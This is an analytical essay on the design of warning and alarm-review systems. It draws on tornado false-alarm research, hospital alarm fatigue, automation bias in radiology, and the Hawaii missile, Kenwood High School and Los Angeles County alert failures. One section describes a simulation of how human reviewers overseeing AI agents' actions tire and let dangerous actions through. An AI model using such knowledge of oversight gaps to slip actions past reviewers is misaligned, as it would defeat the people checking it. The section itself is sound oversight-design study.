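Officials have good reasons to want a second opinion before issuing a public warning. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 and the evacuation alert that Los Angeles County mistakenly sent countywide in January 2025 both alarmed people who were in no danger. False warnings may also lead people to ignore the next real one. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, a form of alarm fatigue that can affect a whole town.

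Waiting for confirmation is easiest to justify when nobody needs the message to escape. When Kerr County flooded again in July 2026, the sheriff's department received a report of two bodies just as it was preparing a press release. The sheriff held the report back while searchers looked for the bodies for about four hours and found nothing, as The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026) recounts. The wait delayed a press briefing but no evacuations.

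*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best evidence that false warnings lead to deaths. The study compared casualties from American tornadoes up to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had been false. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The national share of false warnings fell over the period, which the study estimates reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

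These results don't mean that fewer warnings would save lives. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and advance notice affected casualties about equally, which suggests that improving one at the expense of the other would do little to reduce casualties. The weather service later reduced its false alarms, but it also missed more tornadoes and gave shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

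About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual false alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether that person would take protective action.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and people may overestimate how readily they would take shelter. Residents also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado lands five miles away, some may count the warning as false and others may not. Other survey research found that people's responses did vary with the actual local false-alarm rate, even though they couldn't estimate it accurately. But places with many false alarms may be more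 dangerous for reasons that Simmons and Sutter couldn't fully account for, such as weaker housing.

Even if the larger estimates are right, they are a poor reason to delay one urgent warning. In a county where 30 of the last 40 warnings were false, another false one raises the share only from 75% to 75.6%. The risk is greater in a town that has had only one evacuation order, because a second, false order would make half of its orders wrong. People may also lose patience with false evacuation orders faster than with false tornado warnings, because leaving home takes more effort than going down to a basement.

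### Shortening the delay

The remedies apply to different stages of the delay. The table gives the minutes lost at each stage, using the sheriff's timeline for Kerr County, McChrystal Group's for Altadena and Suárez's disputed account for Valencia.

| | Between an early sign of danger and the request or report that prompted a decision | Deciding | Passing on and sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr County | 188, from the first flood warning | 1 | 38 |
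| Western Altadena | 83, from the first confirmed building fire there | About 42 | About 25 |
| Valencia | More than 195, from the remark about the ravine | Up to 176, including sending | Not known separately |

**Delegating authority to the duty officer.** A duty officer is already at work and likely to hear the first reports directly. In Valencia, delegating the decision could have saved more than two hours if the duty officer had agreed with Suárez. McChrystal Group found Los Angeles County's evacuation policies "often unclear and contradictory". *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, by the county's chief executive (Nicchitta, 2026), describes several changes the county is now making. The emergency office's representative at the command post is to start changes to evacuation zones without waiting for a colleague elsewhere. The county is also reminding firefighters and deputies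 that they may begin an evacuation themselves.

The main objection to delegation is that more people will be able to send a mistaken order, and some of them will see only part of the emergency. Delegation also does little good if the person with authority is too busy to use it. Kerr County's sergeant approved the alert within a minute, but neither dispatcher was free to send it. A small county therefore needs someone other than its dispatchers to send alerts, perhaps in a neighbouring county or a state office.

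Officials can approve the wording and translations of a warning in advance, leaving only the place and the danger to fill in. If Valencia's officials had done this, they would not have had to correct accents during a flood. Los Angeles County's plan includes alert templates for the same reason. A template can still give the wrong instruction. Telling people to stay at home may protect them from a flooded road but endanger anyone living on a ground floor, so each template should cover one kind of danger and one clear action.

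An agency can decide in advance what will trigger a warning. Los Angeles County's fire department now issues an evacuation warning for every zone next to one under an evacuation order. In Altadena, this rule would probably have helped more than faster approval. Eastern Altadena had evacuation orders in the evening, so the neighbouring zones to the west could have had a warning hours before 3.25am, without anyone seeing fire there first. Zones further west would still have waited, and in most fires the rule will warn some people whose homes are never in danger.

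Several Texas legislators favoured automatic flood alerts after the 2025 disaster. The obvious trigger is the height of the river, which has to be measured by a working gauge. In July 2026 Kerr County had nine on the Guadalupe, including one on each of the two forks at its head, which together run for more than 40 miles. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) reports that the county's new emergency coordinator would decide when to sound the sirens, and that the rules for doing so were unfinished. A local official wanted automation because he had no faith in a system with "somebody who actually has to push the button".

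Two weeks later the county flooded again. It sent 59 phone alerts, starting at 1.36am, and sounded three sirens as the water rose. One person died in the county, compared with 119 the year before. We can learn little about the alerts from this comparison, because people had seen nearby areas flood for two days and emergency crews were already in place. The Texas Tribune (2026) also quotes a weather service hydrologist as saying that the water "came down all at once" in 2025 but was more spread out in 2026.

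Under a deadline rule, a lower-ranking officer may send a warning if a senior official neither approves nor refuses it within a set time. With a 15-minute limit, Suárez could have sent his draft at about 6pm, more than two hours before the real alert. Pradas could still have refused, but she would have had to do so explicitly and on the record. The limit should be short when people need time to escape, and it needs a clear starting point, such as a written or recorded request. The disputed phone call in Altadena couldn't have started a deadline, because nobody can now establish what the firefighters asked for. In Kerr County, a deadline for approval would not have helped, but with a five-minute deadline for sending, the job could have passed to somebody less busy.

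### AI detection and human approval

AI may help most with the first stage of the delay, before anyone asks for a warning. Los Angeles County's fire department is testing OroraTech, which uses AI to find hot spots in data from more than 25 satellites. The department wants it to track fires and windblown embers when aircraft can't fly, as happened above Altadena. It has also added FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme, to its commanders' software. People still approve the warnings, with fire officials choosing which zones to evacuate and the emergency office sending the message. In Altadena, better detection could have shortened the 83 minutes before the radio report, but the county would still have needed to shorten the 67 minutes after it.

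Some simpler systems already send messages without approval, as ShakeAlert does for earthquakes. Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country* reports that US Geological Survey river monitors send automatic notifications to phones in Texas. These tell people about the water without ordering them to leave. A county could automatically send such readings to everyone along a river while an official decides whether to order an evacuation, so that people awake at 3am could move to higher ground before any order came.

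## Designing a check that catches mistakes

A reviewer can answer every alarm promptly and still contribute nothing. Suppose the evidence makes no difference to the reviewer's decisions, so that true and false alarms have the same chance *a* of approval. The expected cost per alarm of confirming first is then

$$a(1-p)F + (1-a)pL + paD(t) + r$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of (1 − *p*)*F*, the expected loss from acting on every alarm, and *pL*, the expected loss from ignoring every alarm. An average is never lower than the smaller of the two, so the operator would do at least as well by always acting or always ignoring, whichever has the smaller expected loss, and would save the delay and the reviewer's time.

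A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether they can tell true alarms from false ones. In the worked example, one alarm in ten is true, a false action counts as a loss of 1, and a missed event counts as a loss of 100. A good reviewer approves 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, or 18.5% of all alarms. Someone who approved 18.5% of alarms at random would have the same approval rate, but the expected loss per alarm would be about 8.3 even with no delay, compared with 0.6 for the good reviewer and 0.9 for acting on every alarm at once.

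Few reviewers are that bad, but ordinary working conditions push them in that direction. Alarm fatigue and the rarity of real events tend to make them dismiss true alarms, and deference to the machine tends to make them approve false ones.

### Alarm fatigue

Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. Four nurse researchers then reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

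Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of those episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who had learned to expect that this alarm would not require treatment would usually have been right.

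The 88.8% figure doesn't describe a typical patient, because one person with weak heart signals produced 45% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues judged. They also didn't measure how staff responded to the alarms.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured nurses' responses by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. The more alarms needing no action a patient had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to that patient's next potentially critical alarm. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a heavy workload, and the study was too small to separate the two.

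In a larger study at the same hospital, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm needed action, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The hospital concludes that its nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. Some of the slowness that looks like fatigue may therefore be sensible prioritising.

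Swedish data fit this explanation. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm severe alarms but about 21 seconds longer to confirm less severe ones, a difference that an average response time would hide. The study couldn't determine which alarms were true. Still, busy staff seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they think are important, so the greatest risk is a real emergency that sets off an alarm that looks minor.

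*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no common definition of alarm fatigue. Most of the methods used to measure it were questionnaires. Attempts to reduce it have had mixed success. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports that responses in two intensive-care units were no faster after a programme for staff, but the analysis left out responses longer than 20 seconds, which are the most likely to harm a patient.

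### Missing what is rare

People also miss things because they rarely see them, even when they aren't tired. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

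The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real. Laboratory experiments that changed only the rarity of the target also found that people missed more targets when they were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites one in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The rates in the mammogram study shouldn't be taken as normal, though, because some of its cancers came from old mammograms that radiologists had already read as clear.

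The relevant rate for someone who reviews alarms is *p*, the share of alarms that are true. In the earlier rare-event detector example, *p* was about 1%, so true alarms would be as rare for the reviewer as cancer was in the clinic.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy cases) than in the experiment (27%), though that difference could be chance. Using each setting's error rates in the worked example, with *p* at 1%, gives an expected loss per alarm of about 0.51 for the clinic and 0.40 for the experiment, before counting any delay. Both are much lower than the 0.99 loss from acting at once. If *p* were 10%, a reviewer who still missed 30% of true alarms would be far worse than no reviewer, but reviewers would probably miss fewer because real events would be more familiar. An organisation that improves its detector therefore has to measure its reviewers'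 error rates again as well as recalculate *p*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which three remedies failed to remove the effect: making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image into two halves. In the paper's own experiments with students, planting targets and giving immediate feedback improved detection, but mainly of targets that resembled the planted ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found planted cases no better than having two people screen each image.

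### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

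| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This study shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the study didn't test the radiologists without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been harder to grade.

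Experience may protect people better in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the software, but only 23% when it marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each group made only 30 of these readings, so the difference is only suggestive.

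A reviewer who defers to the detector has a high *f*, the chance of approving a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example never dismissed a true alarm but approved 80% of false ones, and that harm in a real event again grows steadily to 100 over an hour. Waiting for that reviewer would be worthwhile only if they answered within about a minute, compared with almost five minutes for one who approved 10% of false alarms.

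Deference can also lower *s* if the machine marks some alarms as low priority. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at those cancers.

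Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Reviewers can still benefit from a machine's help. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, also in Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The advice was useful on balance, despite any mistakes it caused. A review process should keep that benefit while making it easier to notice when the machine is wrong.

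### How many alarms one person can review

Sending more cases to a reviewer can make the reviewer worse at judging them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands. A guard program scores each proposed action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. Turan assumes that this person catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

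Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never sends them for review or because a tired reviewer approves them. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
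| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, not a study of people, and it uses an assumed fatigue curve and 125 actions that Turan labelled alone. The curve guarantees that too much review eventually does harm. With *C* at 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to its 20% floor by about the 65th action and stays there for almost half of the 125. Real reviewers may tire more slowly, recover after a break or make mistakes from the start, so 25 is no guide to a real limit.

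The table is more useful for comparing remedies. If the reviewer's capacity is 25, choosing the best threshold reduces misses from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 while still reviewing everything reduces them to 39%. In this model, adding a reviewer to share the work reduces misses slightly more than tuning the guard, and doing both reduces them much more. No threshold makes the result good, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and the guard was poor at telling them apart.

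An operator can often reduce the load without changing the threshold by dealing with the few sources that cause most of the alarms. One patient in San Francisco with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody adjusted the monitor. Drew and colleagues note that staff could have turned one of the alarms into a silent message and raised the heart-rate limit for another. Seattle similarly suspended police response to its worst burglar alarms.

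If there are still too many alarms, the operator can cap how many each person reviews in an hour or a shift. The cap has to be based on how the reviewers' own accuracy changes over a shift, which planted cases can measure. Alarms above the cap can go to another reviewer or fall under the timeout rule, but they shouldn't be left waiting in a queue. Severe alarms should have a separate queue so that a burst of minor ones can't delay them.

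### What to show the reviewer and what to ask

The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind the alarm, and many screens leave most of it out. The San Francisco monitors recorded seven electrical views of the heart, called leads, but displayed only two. With all seven, the nurse researchers could settle 94% of the alarms without any other data. In one false alarm, six leads seemed to show a deadly rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues think the false pattern probably came from a right-handed patient doing something like brushing their teeth. The screen didn't show the seventh lead, so a nurse relying on the display would have seen what looked like an emergency.

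It is less clear whether reviewers should see the evidence before the machine's verdict. Sánchez suggests that clinicians should form their own view first, but presents this as an untested idea. It is also harder to apply fully in alarm review, because reviewers already know from the alarm that the detector has flagged something. The screen can hide only the details, such as the type of event detected and the detector's confidence.

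Withholding the location as well as the label would waste time. Sánchez also hypothesizes that AI helps clinicians most when it points to something they can check quickly, and least when its conclusion takes as much work to check as to reach. A school security system could apply this by marking part of a camera image, having a reviewer identify the object, and only then showing that the software had labelled it a gun.

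Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that showing users the probability of each answer, teaching them how the system reaches its answers and making them feel accountable could reduce automation bias. But Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a prediction may increase trust without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of the question affects what people find. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared, but it came back when other researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item was the target. Reviewing an alarm has to end in a decision about whether to act, so rewording the question can't solve the problem alone.

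Asking reviewers for a judgement before offering an approve button is still sensible. A reviewer who has to enter a description such as "man carrying umbrella" has to look at the picture, and somebody can later compare the answer with what happened. The studies here don't test whether this improves accuracy, but the experiments with forced waiting suggest that locking the button for a few seconds is a poor substitute.

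The extra time is justified only if better decisions reduce the expected loss by more than the delay adds. In the worked example, 30 more seconds per alarm adds about 0.08 to the expected loss, excluding the reviewer's pay. Raising the share of true alarms that the reviewer approves from 95% to 96% would more than offset that. If the longer answer only helped the reviewer reject false alarms, it would have to cut wrong approvals from 10% to about 1% to offset the delay.

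Reviewers also need a question with a definite answer. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, who sorted the same 125 actions by risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. People might differ less, but "Is this dangerous?" lets each reviewer apply a personal standard. "Is anyone in this picture holding a firearm?" leaves less room for personal standards, and the operator can decide separately what to do about each answer.

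Some alarms can't be settled with the detector's own data, however well the screen presents it, but another source can help. In the toothbrushing case, the patient's unchanged blood pressure also showed that the heart was beating normally. If software can read such a source, the operator should usually connect it to the detector so that the reviewer doesn't have to check it separately. A person is most useful for collecting evidence that the system can't, for instance by phoning the building or asking the patient.

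Dismissing an alarm should take about as much effort as approving it. If approval takes one click and dismissal requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer will tend to approve, and *f* will rise. If a single button silences an alarm from across the room, as hospital staff can do at a central monitoring station, *s* will probably fall. This recommendation is based on reasoning, because none of the studies here compares the two designs.

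When a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false action, the better way to allow for that is through the standard of evidence, for example by telling reviewers to approve the alarm unless they can see a harmless explanation. Requiring extra paperwork to dismiss an alarm works less well because it influences reviewers most at the end of a long shift, and does so equally for strong and weak evidence. A third option, "can't tell", should send the alarm straight to someone else, so that an unsure reviewer doesn't have to guess.

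### Making a second reviewer independent

A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. Working side by side can remove this benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists having people search in pairs among the attempts that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on double reading, with one study showing a benefit and another showing none.

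The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's "approved" next to an alarm could therefore mislead the second reviewer as much as the machine's verdict does. Software can also be one of the two reviewers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes using AI to replace one of two radiologists and read independently, without advising the other.

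When reviewers are overloaded, splitting the alarms between two people may be better than having both judge every one. Turan's fatigue curve gives a rough comparison, assuming a capacity of 25, dangerous actions spread evenly through the 125 actions, and independent errors. One person reviewing everything would miss about half of the dangerous actions. Two people who both reviewed everything in the same order, with either able to stop an action, would miss about 38%. Two people who each reviewed half of the actions would miss about 23%.

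Double review does poorly in that comparison because both reviewers are tired when they reach the same late cases. If the second reviewer took the cases in reverse order, the pair would miss about 18%, slightly fewer than if they split the work. Reviewers can't take live alarms in reverse order, but staggering their shifts has a similar effect because one is fresh while the other is tiring.

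## Cancelling a false alarm before anyone acts on it

A reviewer who rejects a false alarm prevents no harm until the people acting on it find out. When a system acts first and checks afterwards, a false alarm that the reviewer catches does harm *F*(*t*), where *t* runs until the cancellation reaches those people, which may be long after the reviewer decides. In Hawaii in 2018, and at a Maryland school and in Los Angeles County in 2025, somebody in charge knew within about three minutes that an alert was wrong. The public still waited 38 minutes for a correction by phone in Hawaii and about 20 in Los Angeles County. In Maryland, armed police arrived before the school's principal had noticed the cancellation.

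### Hawaii: 38 minutes to a phone correction

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during the change from night to day shift. Wiley (2018) set out the sequence for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the night staff, so wasn't there to oversee it. At 8.05am the night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack.

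One officer later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" in the drill message, but not "exercise". At 8.07 this officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The confirmation prompt was worded the same way for live alerts and tests, and the officer clicked yes. Nobody else had to approve. People across the state received a phone alert with the instruction "seek immediate shelter", according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018).

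The error came from a person, and no detector had reported a missile. Pacific Command knew there had been no launch, so better radar would have made no difference. A second officer probably would have. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only the officer who sent it believed the attack was real. Requiring two approvals can also block real warnings, but here the second person was in the same room and had heard the same call. Asking them would have taken seconds. (The officer refused to speak to the FCC, which therefore couldn't rule out that they had simply picked the wrong menu item. A second sign-off would have had a good chance of catching that too.)

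The staff realised what had happened at 8.08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. By 8.10 the agency had told the governor, Pacific Command and Honolulu's police that there was no missile. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), an investigation for the state, reports that a supervisor then told the officer to cancel the alert, but the officer just sat there, and a colleague took the mouse and cancelled it. The FCC's timeline puts the cancellation at 8.12. It stopped the alert from reaching any more phones but did not notify the people who had already received it.

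The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8.20, 13 minutes after the alert. The governor shared it four minutes later, having been unable to do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. The correction by phone, television and radio went out at 8.45. Wiley's times divide the 38 minutes as follows:

| Stage | Time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the public had received the alert | 8.07–8.08 | 1 |
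| Cancelling it and telling officials, counties and the media, before meeting to discuss a phone correction | 8.08–8.27 | 19 |
| Choosing the type of message and consulting the federal emergency agency, FEMA | 8.27–8.31 | 4 |
| Writing and sending the correction | 8.31–8.45 | 14 |

Oliveira lists a mistaken belief that the state had to consult FEMA first as one cause of the delay. That belief probably added only a few minutes directly, since everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds once staff got through. The belief may also have discouraged staff from starting sooner, but they spent most of the time on other tasks before the meeting and then on preparing a message of two short sentences.

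No correction was ready because the agency had never planned for a false alert. None of the 20 steps in its missile checklist covered a false alert. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times, but the drill ended after step 7, with the alert sent and the doors secured, so they had no reason during practice to ask how they would retract an alert. Another branch of the agency had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. Oliveira concludes that the delay would not have happened if the agency had developed one in the previous two months.

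Calls from the public jammed the agency's phone lines, which made things worse, though apparently not decisively. No employee reported using the priority phone services available to them, but the FCC found no evidence that congestion had stopped staff from reaching FEMA or local authorities, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

Within weeks, the agency wrote a correction template, put an "all clear" option in the same menu as the alert, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. Under its new rules, two qualified officers must sign in and validate every alert and test, and supervisors must have advance notice of drills. Oliveira recommended a confirmation question that names the action, such as one asking whether the user wants to send a "real world" missile alert. The FCC later required broadcasters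 and others who carry emergency alerts to report a false alert within 24 hours of learning of it (NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*).

### Kenwood High School: a cancellation the principal didn't see

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches images from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023. The county's head of school safety said then that alerts would go to school administrators, school-based police officers and the county police department because "seconds matter" (WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023)).

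On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating a bag of crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged him. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image, thought it closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it to the school system, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. The rest of the sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

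| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04pm | The alert arrives for review |
| 7.05–7.06pm | Two school safety officials and a school safety liaison from the county police review it and cancel it |
| 7.17pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

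The Baltimore Banner printed the same times but attributed them to the school system, so its report doesn't confirm them independently. A later investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education explains much of the 11-minute gap between the cancellation and the principal's call. According to the Banner, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video, enlarged the picture and tried to contact safety staff. The cancellation came in a separate text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

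The underlying problem was that the same alert went to people with different jobs. Fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. Central safety staff were supposed to decide whether it was real. The school system says principals received it only "for awareness", but a principal who sees a picture of an apparent gun at their school will naturally want to act. In effect, either the safety staff or the principal could confirm an alarm and bring in the police, which the school system hadn't intended. The principal decided without knowing that the safety staff had already rejected the alarm.

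The police also had the right information, because their liaison had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But the precinct heard about the alert through the principal and the school's officer, and by the time it reached the officers on the road, it had become a report of a person with a weapon.

It isn't clear that the principal broke a rule anyone had explained. A school system spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with central safety staff. Officials told the inspector general that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but had no attendance records to show it.

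The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required contacting the police. Suppose 1% of alerts involve a real gun and the reviewers, like the one in the worked example, approve 95% of true alarms and dismiss 90% of false ones. About 1 in 1,800 of the alerts they cancel would be real. Someone who thinks a missed gunman is more than 1,800 times as bad as an armed search of a pupil could still argue for sending police to cancelled alerts, but that would mean sending them to every alert and abolishing the review. A school system that wants this policy should adopt it openly.

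Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed (The Baltimore Sun (2025)). Its spokesperson attributed the mistake to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general said instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand. The school system also said the technology had worked as intended, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

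This defence is partly sound, because some false alarms are unavoidable and the school's reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes. But the design also determined who received the alert and how they learned it had been cancelled, and it failed on both.

In November 2026 Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They allege that Omnilert was negligent and the schools lacked adequate procedures. They want damages and an order barring the schools from using such systems until they have procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The case may help settle whether a supplier is liable for a false alarm that its customer's staff had already cancelled. Other schools have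 reason to watch it, since Omnilert says more than 600 use its technology (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts". He also said the district had never had a false positive, but he evidently doesn't count toy guns, because he described contacting the parents of children flagged with them. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that Baltimore County serves far more pupils than Charles County.

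Telling principals only about confirmed alerts would have prevented the Kenwood search. But in a real attack, waiting for a review could delay a principal from locking the doors by one or two minutes. A school can avoid most of that delay by sending the principal the early alert, clearly marked as unreviewed, and leaving it to the reviewers to call the police. A principal who saw or heard a danger directly would still call the police at once.

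### Los Angeles County: the right warning for the wrong people

At 3.56pm on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, a new wildfire in West Hills, but it went to the whole county, which has about 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error to alerting software made by Genasys. The outline of the target area never reached the federal alert system, and the software didn't warn the operators that it was missing.

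It is less certain why the outline disappeared. Genasys suspects a network disruption, but nobody has managed to reproduce the error. Asked whether its software was at fault, the company's chief said "I don't know", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The county's main review of its January alerts didn't examine the mistake. An official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

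The wording made the error worse. The message announced an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming a place, as Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) shows. If it had mentioned West Hills, many people elsewhere could have realized it wasn't meant for them.

The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. Unlike Hawaii's first correction, this one went out as a phone alert, which LAist called "just as loud and jarring" as the original. Nobody in Hawaii had been in danger, but people near the Kenneth Fire still needed to be ready to leave, so a message saying only "false alarm" could have put them at risk. The county's correction instead said the warning was for West Hills.

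For days afterwards, some phones kept receiving old alerts that the county and other agencies had already ended. Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that mobile-phone equipment had lost power and sent out stored messages when it came back on. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later blamed the duplicate and delayed alerts on technical problems, including overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and long alert durations, and found that downed cell towers had not caused them. The county now puts the date and time in the text of each alert so people can recognise an old one.

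Genasys also added a prompt that appears when an operator is about to send an alert to the entire county. This is better than blocking any alert without a target area, because that could leave people beside a fire with no warning. The prompt takes a few seconds, and the operator can then fix the area or, in a county-wide emergency, send the alert as it is.

### A procedure for retracting an alarm

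**An agency should write its retractions before it needs them.** A prepared message would have saved Hawaii most of the 14 minutes between logging in and sending the correction. An agency needs at least two versions, one for an event that isn't happening and one for a real event whose warning went to the wrong people. Both should identify the original alert by its time and subject and tell people what to do now. The second must also name the places where the warning still applies. The agency should also settle the technical details in advance, because part of Hawaii's delay came from deciding which official message category a correction belonged to.

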